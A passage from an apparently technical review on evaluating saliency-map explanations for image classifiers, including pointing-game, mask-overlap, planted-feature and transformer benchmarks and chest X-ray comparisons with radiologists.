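Song and colleagues then smoothed saliency maps without using the image or the model. Such smoothing cannot add information about the model, according to a theorem called the data processing inequality. Yet Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Replacing each value with the maximum in its 3 by 3 neighbourhood improved the ROAR score in 74 comparisons and the ROAD score in 76. These counts don't measure the size of the changes, some of which were small. The scores showed no clear pattern for Grad-CAM maps, which are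 already smooth.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported the same effect on a smaller scale. Its method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM on ROAR, but smoothing its maps brought the two roughly level.

Some of the improvement from smoothing may be real. Blurring a noisy map adds no information, but it can make the map a better guide to which regions matter, just as averaging over squares can bring out a pattern hidden by pixel noise. The rectangle result is stronger evidence against the tests, because the rectangle contains no information about the model that smoothing could bring out.

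Scattered random pixels are therefore too weak a control for a map made of broad blobs. A better control is again the same method's map of a different photograph, which is about as smooth.

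## Testing a map against a known answer

The result of a removal test depends on how the tester replaces the removed pixels. Comparing a map with a known correct answer avoids this problem, but correct answers are hard to get. Outlines drawn by people show only where the object is. Stronger tests control the images, the training or the network itself, so the tester knows which pixels could have affected the output.

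### Boxes and masks drawn by people

The **pointing game** tests only a map's highest point. The point counts as a hit if it lies inside the hand-drawn box around the object, and a method's score is its share of hits over a dataset. Two useful controls are a random point, which hits a box covering 40 per cent of the image 40 per cent of the time, and the centre of the image, which usually does better.

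**Mask overlap** turns the map into a mask and computes its IoU with the marked object. This accounts for the whole highlighted area, but it gives higher scores to maps that cover the whole object. Suppose a network recognises dogs by the head alone, and the head makes up 15 per cent of the dog's area in the image. A map that highlights exactly the head has an IoU of 0.15, while a map that highlights the entire dog has an IoU of 1. Both maps always score a hit in the pointing game.

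Both tests measure localisation. Their results are relevant to faithfulness only if separate evidence shows that the model uses the marked object, even when radiologists made the marks.

### How the cut-off changes the ranking

Mask overlap also needs a cut-off to decide which pixels belong to the mask. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to detect melanoma in images of skin lesions and compared seven methods on 500 test images with outlined lesions. After scaling each map to run from 0 to 1, Aksoy measured its IoU with the lesion at different cut-offs:

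| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | AUC-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Integrated Gradients, blur version | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.047 | 0.098 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.151 | 0.079 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
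| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

LIME ranks fourth at a cut-off of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7, although its score never changes. Its maps apparently had only two values, so every cut-off gave the same mask, while the other methods' masks shrank as the cut-off rose.

The paper claims that the cut-off can alter rankings "by over 200 percentage points", but this figure comes from the percentage gap between a method's AUC-IoU and its IoU at a single cut-off, not from a change in rank. For plain Integrated Gradients, that gap goes from −33 to +203 per cent, yet the method ranks last at all three cut-offs.

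Aksoy's remedy is AUC-IoU, the area under the curve of IoU against the cut-off, computed from 19 cut-offs between 0.05 and 0.95. This prevents anyone from picking a convenient cut-off, but the result still depends on how the map's values are spread out. If one lesion pixel has a value of 1, the rest of the lesion 0.6 and the background 0, the area is about 0.55. Squaring every value keeps the pixels in the same order, but the area falls to about 0.31. Masks made from the top 5, 10 or 25 per cent of pixels avoid this problem because they depend only on the order.

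Grad-CAM also scored higher on large lesions (an AUC-IoU of 0.171) than on small ones (0.046), partly because even a random mask overlaps more with a large lesion. All these scores measure how well a map locates the lesion. The study did not test whether the classifier, which caught only 60 per cent of the melanomas, relied on the lesion or on the skin around it.

### Grids of images

A grid of photographs provides a known answer without any outlines. In the grid pointing game, the tester arranges images of different classes in a grid, usually 2 by 2, and makes a map for one of those classes. The score is the share of positive importance that falls in the right cell:

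L = positive importance in the cell / positive importance in the whole grid

A map that spreads importance evenly over four cells scores ¼. The test assumes that evidence for a class appears only in that class's cell, which can be false. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, show a grid with two dog breeds in opposite corners, where one dog's features also affected the logit for the other breed. A faithful map of that grid would lose points for showing this effect.

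Their own test, DiFull, guarantees the answer by changing the network. Each image passes through the convolutional layers separately and gets its own classification head, so pixels in one cell cannot affect another cell's logit. Any importance in a disconnected cell is therefore an error. Two opposite corners contain the same class, which exposes methods that highlight a class wherever it appears. Rao and colleagues made 2,000 maps per method for each test, on VGG-19 and ResNet-152. With each method at its usual layer, they found:

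| Method | Ordinary grid | Disconnected grid |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, Input×Gradient | Poor | Nearly perfect |
| LRP | Good | Nearly perfect |
| Grad-CAM | Good | Worse, because it highlighted both copies of the class |
| RISE | Poor | Poor |

Grad-CAM's error comes from averaging the gradients. Suppose a channel has an activation of 4 on both copies, with a gradient of 1 on the connected copy and 0 on the other. The average gradient over these two cells is ½, so Grad-CAM gives each copy a value of 2. LayerCAM does not average the gradients, so it gives the connected copy 4 and the other 0. It also avoided this error in the experiment. In an ordinary network with a pooling head, both copies would affect the logit, so highlighting both would be correct.

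The nearly perfect scores are also weak evidence that the maps are accurate. Gradient methods pass almost automatically because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. DiFull can reveal a definite error, but not whether a map ranks the connected pixels correctly.

The layer mattered as much as the method. When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient at the last convolutional layer, both did about as well as Grad-CAM on the ordinary grid. So Grad-CAM's usual advantage on that grid came largely from explaining only the end of the network. On VGG-19, heavily blurring the Integrated Gradients maps computed at the input also raised their score above Grad-CAM's. Blurring helped Input×Gradient on VGG-19 too, but not on the ResNets or on a VGG-19 with batch normalisation.

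Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, used mosaics with two images of the target class and two of other classes. They left the network unchanged, so the answer again depended on the assumption that evidence for a class appears only in its own images. They also scored negative importance, which should fall on the other classes:

- Precision is the share of all positive importance that falls on the target class.
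- Specificity is the share of the importance on the other classes that is negative.

If a map puts 30 units of positive importance on the target class, and 10 positive and 5 negative units on the other classes, its precision is 0.75 but its specificity is 0.33. A method that rarely gives negative values can therefore have high precision and low specificity.

On 10,000 ImageNet mosaics, LRP and KernelSHAP did best overall, but no method did well on every measure. The highest average specificity on ResNet-50 was below 0.6, while guessing would give about 0.5. Precision was much lower for mosaics of two similar mountain dog breeds than for mosaics of cats and sports cars. The maps may have failed there, or the network may have used features the two breeds share.

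The methods ranked fairly consistently from one mosaic to the next. Krippendorff's α for precision on ResNet-50 was 0.71 on the ImageNet mosaics, compared with at most 0.48 in the pixel-removal tests that Tomsett and colleagues ran on a smaller network. But a consistent ranking can still be wrong. Fresz and colleagues point out that a method that marked only a single pixel in the right image would get a perfect score.

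### Features planted in the training data

A planted feature can show whether a method finds a shortcut, but only if the model has to use that feature. Adding a watermark to every photograph of one class is not enough, because the model can still classify the photographs by recognising the object. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* describes an earlier dataset with this flaw, in which the background perfectly predicted whether an image showed a dog or a bird. A model trained on it could reach high accuracy using the background, the animal or both.

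The paper's solution was to randomise the labels first:

1. Take photographs of two bird species and keep each label with probability r, otherwise flip it. With r = ½, the birds carry no information about the new labels.
2. Add a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue to the images with one of the new labels.
3. Train a network. Without the planted feature, its expected accuracy cannot exceed the larger of r and 1 − r.
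4. Measure the share of the map's absolute importance that falls in the altered region.

This region must include every place where the feature could appear, even in unaltered images, because the absence of a watermark is also evidence. When r = ½, a network that is nearly always right must rely almost entirely on this region, so the share should be close to 100 per cent.

The 2021 experiments used 100 trained ResNet-34 networks, 70 of which exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. None of the five methods tested (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently placed close to 100 per cent of its importance in the regions known to matter. SHAP did best, with 69 per cent. Those regions covered 40 per cent of the image on average, so a random map would get 40 per cent. The maps often highlighted a watermark's location better when the watermark was present than when its absence was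 the evidence.

Raising r makes the bird more useful for predicting the label, so the network has an alternative to the planted feature. Suppose r = 0.8 and the network is always right. Accuracy is 0.5 with no information, at most 0.8 with only the bird, and 1 whenever the watermark is available. The watermark's Shapley value for accuracy is then at least ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.35. Since the total gain in accuracy is 0.5, the watermark should get at least 70 per cent of the credit. SHAP's share for the watermark fell as r rose, as it should. For the other kinds of planted feature, no method showed this trend.

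### Scenes with removable parts

Computer-generated scenes let a tester remove part of an object without leaving a grey patch or relying on an inpainting model. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built 50 species of cartoon bird, each with a unique combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To test a part's importance, they rendered the same scene without it and measured how far the logit fell.

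The training set includes birds with missing parts, because a bird with no beak would otherwise be unlike anything in it. Each one counts as an example of every species that matches its remaining parts. This solves the problem of unfamiliar images better than any fill, but only for models trained this way.

The framework covers 24 combinations of model and explanation method. It adds up a heatmap's scores within each part and compares the totals with the effects of removing parts. It also checks the map against the sets of parts that are enough to identify each species. If the beak and tail are enough to identify one species, an accurate model must use those two parts or some other sufficient set, and a good map should highlight every part in at least one such set.

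Hesse and colleagues put "ground truth" in quotation marks because removing one part at a time assumes that the model handles each part separately. If either the beak or the tail is enough on its own for the classification, both may get an importance of zero, as with the two boats, and a map that divides the credit between them would look wrong.

### When visible features get the credit anyway

A method can highlight a planted watermark only because it has bright pixels and sharp edges. To rule this out, the tester needs comparison maps from a model that did not learn the watermark as a shortcut. *Feature salience*, from February 2026, makes this comparison with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each class had it, and in a third, no image did.

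The study trained 25 small CNNs on each version. The networks for which the watermark was a clue did use it, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the test images had watermarks spread evenly over cats and dogs. The maps, however, barely reflected this. The study measured relative importance on the watermark (RIW):

RIW = average importance of a watermark pixel / average importance of a pixel in the whole image

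RIW was around 2 for all three kinds of network when the test image had a watermark, and around 1 when it didn't. The next table shows how much of the variation in RIW each factor explained. Its last two rows use an edge filter's output and the image itself in place of saliency maps.

| Method | Watermark in the test image or not | Watermark tied to dogs or spread evenly in training |
|---|---|---|
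| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 2% |
| GradientSHAP | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% |
| Laplace edge filter | 39% | 0% |
| Raw image | 51% | 0% |

The edge filter subtracts four times a pixel's value from the sum of its four neighbours, so it cannot depend on the model. Yet it highlighted the watermark much as the five methods did. Maps for networks that had never seen a watermark gave it even more importance than maps for networks that had learned to use it.

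Edges are only part of the explanation. When the researchers reversed the colour encoding, so that 0 meant white instead of black, the edge filter's output stayed the same, but GradientSHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Integrated Gradients did the same for the networks trained with watermarks. This looks like the black-baseline problem again, since a bright watermark is far from zero under the usual encoding and close to zero under the reversed one. LRP-αβ and deconvolution kept highlighting the watermark.

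A second experiment, on 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, varied the lightness of the whole image. Every method except deconvolution gave the lightness channel more importance in brighter images, whether or not lightness had been a clue in training.

These results do not prove that the maps were unfaithful, because a network can use a feature that carries no information about the class. If one pixel contains a useful signal plus the watermark's brightness, and another contains only the watermark's brightness, subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so a good model uses both. Even the networks that had never seen a watermark reacted to it. Their AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had one. Some importance on the watermark was therefore justified in all three cases.

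The comparison also used absolute values, which keep the image's shape visible even in maps from random networks, so signed maps might have separated the three kinds of network better. The study did not test Grad-CAM or LIME and used only small CNNs, with default settings for each method. Even so, its results suggest that a benchmark with a conspicuous planted feature can make a method look better than it is.

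### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In most of these tests, the tester knows where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help someone who does not. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, some of which contained a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background tied to one class. To check whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85 per cent of these images switched to the class tied to the signal, the network counted as "spurious". If fewer than 10 per cent switched for every signal and class, it counted as normal.

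They then compared maps from the two kinds of network, using the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation:

| Images | Comparison | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| With the signal | Spurious network's map against a mask of the signal | Low similarity, because the map misses a known shortcut |
| Without the signal | Spurious against normal network | High similarity, because the user sees nothing unusual |
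| With the signal | Normal against spurious network | High similarity, because the map may raise a false alarm |

When the tester knew the signal, the maps could reveal the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. None of the methods reliably exposed the network that relied on a spurious signal when the tester did not know the signal and had only clean images. Some maps also suggested that the normal network relied on a signal it did not use, which fits the 2026 results.

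The methods fail on clean images partly because those images contain no tag for even a perfect map to highlight. Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may never choose an image that contains it, or may overlook it when it appears.

A study with 200 participants had similar results. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, either alone or with SmoothGrad maps or one of two other kinds of explanation, and rated whether they would recommend the classifier for use. None of the explanations helped them detect spurious signals without a warning that there might be some. With a warning, only an explanation based on named concepts helped, and only when the signals were visible.

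*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It also compares explanations from spurious and normal models. This is easier than the task most users face, because users who don't suspect a shortcut in their model rarely have a clean version to compare it with.

A method that finds a planted tag may still miss natural shortcuts, which are often more diffuse. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner. If a scanner makes every X-ray slightly brighter or grainier, the evidence is spread over the whole image, and a faithful map might be almost uniform. After rescaling, small random differences could look like meaningful highlights. A heatmap only marks locations, so it cannot show that the important feature was the image's overall brightness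 or grain.

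## Benchmarks that rank the methods, on convolutional networks and transformers

Using the method that won a published benchmark takes less time than running every test on every method, but it works only if the measures behind the ranking agree with each other and the order also holds on networks outside the benchmark. There is only weak evidence for either condition.

### LATEC: 17 methods and 20 measures

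LATEC, the 2024 benchmark by Klein and colleagues, covers images, 3D volumes and point clouds, with three datasets and three networks for each. It scores up to 17 methods on 20 measures. Eleven test faithfulness, six test robustness (how little a map changes when the input changes slightly) and three test complexity (how concentrated the map is). This makes 7,560 combinations, of which 2,700 are for ordinary images.

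The measures have different units, so LATEC compares ranks instead of raw scores:

1. For each measure, standardise the scores and take the median for every combination of network and dataset.
2. Average these medians and rank the methods by the result.
3. Report the mean and median of each method's ranks over all the measures of one criterion. Also report their standard deviation, which shows how much the measures disagree.

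The measures disagree a lot. Klein and colleagues tested whether a method's ranks varied less from measure to measure than random ranks would. The ranks of occlusion, Input×Gradient, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT (which compares activations with those on a baseline image) did so in only about 27 per cent of cases. The test is not very sensitive with three to eleven measures per criterion, so the other 73 per cent were not necessarily random. The measures agreed much better on KernelSHAP, but mostly by ranking it low, with an average faithfulness rank on images of about 14 out of 17.

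An average rank can also hide large disagreements between measures. One attention method, which filters attention by relevance, had a median rank of 6 but came first on ROAD and last on another faithfulness measure.

Expected Gradients ranked best overall, and Klein and colleagues recommend it as a first choice in many situations. On images, its average robustness rank was 4.2, against 5.5 for the runner-up. But three of the six robustness measures are variants of one idea, and each method's rank varied by at most one place across them. Expected Gradients came first on all three and sixth, seventh and ninth on the others. Counting the three variants as one measure would leave it in first place but cut its lead from 1.3 ranks to about 0.6. On point clouds, its average faithfulness rank was only 8 out of 14.

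Expected Gradients also came last on all three complexity measures for images, while LRP came first. Like the entropy in Efficient MPRT, these measures ignore where the scores are in the map. An even 10,000-pixel blob over a boat counts as more complex than 500 bright specks scattered across the photograph. Klein and colleagues noticed that class activation maps scored badly despite looking tidier than most, and advise caution with the complexity results.

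### What changes in a transformer

Grad-CAM needs a grid of activations, and a standard vision transformer can provide one because it divides the image into a grid of patches. In ViT-B/16, the grid is 14 by 14, with 768 numbers for each patch. Software arranges these numbers by patch position and treats each of the 768 as a channel.

Choosing a layer is less straightforward. The classifier computes its output from a class token, an extra list of numbers that belongs to no patch. After the last block, the patches can no longer affect the class token, so their gradients are zero. Grad-CAM therefore usually uses the patch activations at the start of that block. These affect the logit through attention rather than a plain average, so Grad-CAM no longer gives the exact breakdown of the logit that it gives on a CNN with a pooling head.

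**Attention rollout** uses the attention weights instead. If A_L holds the weights of layer L, averaged over its parallel attention heads, and I is the identity matrix, then

R_L = ½ (A_L + I) R_{L−1}, with R₀ = I

The identity matrix stands for the skip connection. Suppose that in layer 1 the hull patch attends only to the mast patch, and the class token attends only to itself. In layer 2, the class token attends only to the hull patch. After layer 1, the hull patch's representation counts as half hull and half mast. After layer 2, the class token counts as half itself, a quarter hull and a quarter mast, and the map shows the two patch shares.

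Rollout does not use the target class, so, like Eigen-CAM, it gives the same map for "boat" and "dock". It also ignores what the attended patches contain and whether their content is evidence for or against the class.

**AttnLRP** starts from the target logit and sends relevance backwards. Where an attention weight multiplies a patch's value, it gives half the relevance to each factor. It then passes the weights' half back through the softmax that produced them. If zⱼ is an attention score before the softmax, aⱼ the weight it becomes and Rⱼ the weight's relevance, the rule simplifies to

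R(zⱼ) = zⱼ × (Rⱼ − aⱼ Σₖ Rₖ)

Suppose two scores of 1 become two weights of ½, and the weights have relevances of 2 and 0. The rule assigns the scores relevances of 1 and −1, so the total relevance falls from 2 to 0. AttnLRP's pixel scores therefore need not add up to the logit.

### Which rankings failed to transfer

In an August 2026 benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods on a ResNet-50 and seven transformers. ViT-B/16 is the standard transformer design. Swin-B restricts attention to small windows, PVT-v2 shrinks the grid that patches attend to, and MaxViT-S alternates local and global attention. MobileViT-v2 combines attention with convolutions, and two sizes of EfficientViT replace the softmax with a linear formula that takes less computation. They ran rollout and AttnLRP only on ViT-B/16, because the other networks lack the class token that rollout needs and the AttnLRP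 software has no rules for their forms of attention.

The benchmark scored localisation with the pointing game, using a box around each object, and with the share of the map's importance that fell inside the object's exact outline:

| Network | Grad-CAM, peak in box | VarGrad, peak in box | Grad-CAM, share in outline | VarGrad, share in outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
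| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Random map | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Grad-CAM had a perfect pointing score on three networks but did no better than chance on EfficientViT-B2. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.97 on ResNet-50 but 0.49 on ViT-B/16. Integrated Gradients dropped from 0.92 to about 0.64 on four of the transformers, but only to 0.90 on the other three.

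The boxes inflated the scores of class activation maps. They covered 59 per cent of the image on average, usually in the middle, so a broad central blob nearly always has its peak inside. Where Grad-CAM scored perfectly, only 51 to 60 per cent of its importance fell inside the outline. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that its dominance is largely an artefact of the boxes. That slightly overstates the case, because by the outline measure Grad-CAM still clearly beats VarGrad on three networks, clearly loses on three and ties on two.

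For each pair of networks, they also correlated the pointing-game rankings of the methods, and the average Spearman correlation was only 0.35. Noise in the rankings could be part of the reason it is so low, just as LIME's noise limits its agreement with other methods. The paper doesn't report how well a ranking from half the images predicts the ranking from the other half on the same network, which would show how high the correlation between networks could go.

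The scores may be noisier than the stated sample of 1,000 images suggests. On the last five networks in the table, 53 of the 55 pointing scores are multiples of 0.02, as expected from a sample of 50 images. With 50 images, a score of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.06, compared with 0.01 for 1,000. Grad-CAM's fall from 1.00 to 0.55 is too large to be noise, but many of the smaller differences that determine the ranks could be.

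### Why faithfulness correlation separated nothing

Faithfulness correlation replaces a random set of pixels, measures how far the output falls, and repeats this with other sets. It then correlates the falls with the total importance the map assigns to each set. In the August benchmark, the average correlation for every method on every network was between −0.072 and 0.085. A test across 11 methods found no evidence that they differed (p = 0.57).

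The settings probably explain most of this. Each set had 224 pixels, or 0.4 per cent of the image, and hiding so few scattered pixels hardly changes a prediction. The benchmark also used only 20 sets per image instead of the software's default of 100. Correlations computed from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of about 1/√19, or 0.23. The typical standard deviation from image to image in the benchmark was also 0.23, so the scores look like pure chance. They aren't evidence that the maps are equally faithful. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings.

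### Max-sensitivity and the 17.2

Max-sensitivity measures robustness. It makes several slightly altered copies of an image, computes a map for each, and keeps the largest change from the original map:

max over small δ of ‖M(x + δ) − M(x)‖

Software commonly divides this by a measure of size to make it relative. If the divisor is the size of the original map, a score of 0.2 means that the largest change was a fifth of that size. A lower score means a more stable map, but not necessarily a better one, since a map that never changes scores 0. Attention rollout had the lowest score on ViT-B/16, 0.09, and its maps were nearly flat.

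Grad-CAM++ had an instability score of 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.2 on ViT-B/16, about 90 times as high. These scores are averages over images from a single random seed, with three altered copies per image, so a few extreme images can dominate them. When Nishankar and colleagues repeated the test on 100 images, the mean on ViT-B/16 was 18.1, but the median was only 2.0 and the worst image scored 523. Judged by medians, Grad-CAM++ was still about 11 times less stable on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50, which is a serious problem. On MaxViT-S, it failed to produce a usable map for 78 of the 100 images.

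The cause seems to be the denominator in the Grad-CAM++ weights, which Lerma and Lucas had already seen come close to zero on VGG-16. Nishankar and colleagues argue that attention across the whole image makes this more common, because many terms of opposite sign can cancel. Grad-CAM++ was as stable as Grad-CAM on Swin-B and PVT-v2, which fits this explanation but does not isolate the cause. The denominator can also reach zero because patch values, unlike activations after a ReLU, can be negative.

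Plain Grad-CAM's score depended heavily on the software. It averaged 1.94 on ViT-B/16 in the main benchmark and 0.27 in the repeat, which used a different implementation.

### A method from the benchmark's own authors

A month later, four of the same five authors proposed *HiLRP*, a relevance method for all these transformers (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026). It sorts a network's operations into four types and applies one rule to each: linear maps, products of two activations, normalisation or gating, and rearrangement. A new network built from these operations therefore needs no new derivation. Like *Playing the Network Backward*, HiLRP treats the attention weights as fixed. This kept 82 per cent of the relevance in their test, against 29 per cent with AttnLRP's softmax rule.

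They compared HiLRP with an improvised version of AttnLRP that falls back on ordinary gradients wherever it lacks a rule. The sums below are the total of the pixel scores divided by the logit, so 1 would be a complete breakdown:

| Network | AttnLRP, sum | HiLRP, sum | AttnLRP, peak in box | HiLRP, peak in box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
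| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The improvised maps locate the object well even when their scores sum to zero, so a localisation benchmark would not reveal that the calculation had failed. HiLRP does better, but on EfficientViT-B1 its pixel scores account for only 13 per cent of the logit. Its relevance adds up exactly only in the operations that the proofs cover, not all the way to the pixels.

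They estimated Shapley values for image segments on 50 images, as a reference that doesn't depend on object boxes. On EfficientViT-B2, the correlation with these values was 0.42 for HiLRP and 0.08 for Grad-CAM. On a smaller Swin and on PVT-v2, the two methods did not differ significantly. The EfficientViT result is reasonable evidence that HiLRP is preferable to Grad-CAM on that model.

The broader claims are less well supported. HiLRP has the highest average pointing score over eight transformers, at 0.91 against 0.87 for Grad-CAM. But Nishankar and colleagues also say that its scores vary least between networks, and in their own table HiLRP's scores range from 0.70 to 0.98, while LIME's range only from 0.80 to 0.90. HiLRP's score of 0.70 is on the standard ViT-B, where Grad-CAM scores 0.93.

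The two papers also conflict with each other. Eleven of the 13 methods have the same pointing scores in both papers on the networks they share, yet the August paper says the scores come from 1,000 images and the September paper says 100. The September paper attributes Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT to the lack of a final spatial grid. The August paper found a 7 by 7 grid, with activations that varied much less from place to place than Swin's. The August explanation is more convincing, since Grad-CAM could not have produced a map without a grid.

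### Same method, different network

Even a method that suits two networks may highlight different things for each. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained models to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated images. They used six pretrained convolutional networks with frozen weights and trained ten small prediction heads on each.

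Grad-CAM maps from different heads on the same network had average correlations of 0.78 to 0.99. Maps from different networks agreed much less, even when the networks predicted the ratings about equally well. LIME showed the same pattern. For a method that masks small patches, the average correlation between networks was near zero, except between the two VGG networks, where it was 0.35.

The contrast partly results from the experimental setup, because heads on one network share all its frozen features, so their maps could hardly differ as much as maps from separately trained networks. The lowest figure, for DenseNet161, may also reflect the chosen layer. Like DenseNet-201's last convolution, that layer supplies only a small share of the channels that reach the head.

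Low agreement between networks does not mean that Grad-CAM failed. Re Depaolini and Hasson found that the VGG models' predictions followed the images' technical quality and had almost no relation to authenticity after accounting for quality. Those models may well have relied on different parts of the image, in which case faithful maps should differ too. A heatmap from one network is therefore poor evidence about another, even when their accuracy is similar.

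### What a ranking can tell about a new model

LATEC and the August benchmark appear to contradict each other on whether rankings transfer between networks. Klein and colleagues found in LATEC that they usually do, except for class activation methods and LRP. But LATEC's image networks were two CNNs and one fairly standard transformer, and it did not measure localisation. The August benchmark covered less standard transformers, and its correlation of 0.35 is for localisation only. Rankings may well transfer between similar networks but not to one with a different kind of attention.

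A method's rank can change as much with the benchmark as with the network. Expected Gradients (GradientSHAP in the August paper) came last on sparseness in LATEC but tied for third of 11 methods on ResNet-50 in August. On max-sensitivity, it came seventh of 17 in LATEC and tenth of 11 on ResNet-50. The August figures may be unreliable, because GradientSHAP is one of the two methods whose pointing scores changed in September. Its score on EfficientViT-B1 fell from 0.86 to 0.64.

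Facts that follow from how a method works are the most likely to apply in other settings. Rollout ignores the target class on every network, and LIME always needs many runs of the model. The ranking of methods by speed should therefore stay fairly similar, even if the times change. In the August benchmark, most gradient and class activation methods took 20 to 40 milliseconds per image, Integrated Gradients and RISE took about half a second or slightly more, LIME took 1.5 seconds, and occlusion took 11 seconds.

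Known failures are also useful warnings. There is good reason to distrust Grad-CAM on a linear-attention transformer until it passes tests on that model, and anyone using Grad-CAM++ on a standard vision transformer should check for unstable or blank maps. Success on one network is much weaker evidence about another, so a method that ranks first on ResNet-50 is worth shortlisting for a new network but still needs testing there.

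## Evidence from chest X-rays and user studies

In a hospital, a saliency map is supposed to help someone who did not build the model. If the map highlights the wrong part of an X-ray, the radiologist should doubt the model's answer. Chest X-rays are well suited to testing this because radiologists can mark where a finding is.

### Two earlier comparisons with radiologists

In 2022, Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and their colleagues compared radiologists with seven saliency methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion. Harvard Medical School announced the study in *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection. Three others independently outlined the same findings and marked the most representative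 point of each, which gave a human score to compare the maps with.

Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best of the seven methods, but it did worse than the radiologists. Averaged over the ten findings, its IoU with the reference outlines was 24 per cent lower than theirs, and its hit rate in the pointing game was 29 per cent lower. The largest gap in IoU was 76 per cent, for lung lesions. Grad-CAM did worse on small, elongated and irregular findings, as expected for a coarse grid enlarged to the size of an X-ray. Its IoU was higher than the radiologists' for atelectasis and consolidation.

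An accurate classifier did not guarantee a well-placed map. The network detected support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, with an AUC of 0.969, but the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on the device only 36 per cent of the time. Saporta's team point out that a poor match could come from a model that relies on something else, a map that misrepresents the model, or both; localisation scores cannot distinguish these cases.

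The team also found that maps overlapped the findings better when the model was more confident, with a Spearman correlation of 0.285. Part of this correlation comes from how they calculated overlap, because they blanked the map whenever the model's probability was below a cut-off, which set the overlap to zero. The pointing game had no such step, and there higher confidence was associated with better localisation for only four of the ten findings.

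Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on X-rays with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) or pneumonia. They treated each pixel's score as a prediction that the pixel belongs to the marked area. Precision is then the share of highlighted pixels that lie in the marked area, and recall is the share of the marked area that the map highlights. The area under the curve of precision against recall (AUPRC) summarises both over all cut-offs:

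| AUPRC | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, the worst method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of all earlier marks, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI, the best method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the finding | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The control in the second row is the most informative because it uses neither the model nor the patient's X-ray. Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from this control on pneumothorax and did worse than it on pneumonia. Only XRAI beat it on both conditions. SmoothGrad maps from a random network located pneumonia better than those from the trained network.

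Arun and colleagues also ran a randomisation check. A method passed if its maps before and after randomisation were less similar to each other than its maps of two different patients. Grad-CAM passed on both datasets. So did Guided Backpropagation, although its maps had hardly changed in the original check on photographs. The criterion may be easier to meet on chest X-rays because they all have much the same layout, which may make two patients' maps quite similar. XRAI, the best method at localisation, failed on both datasets.

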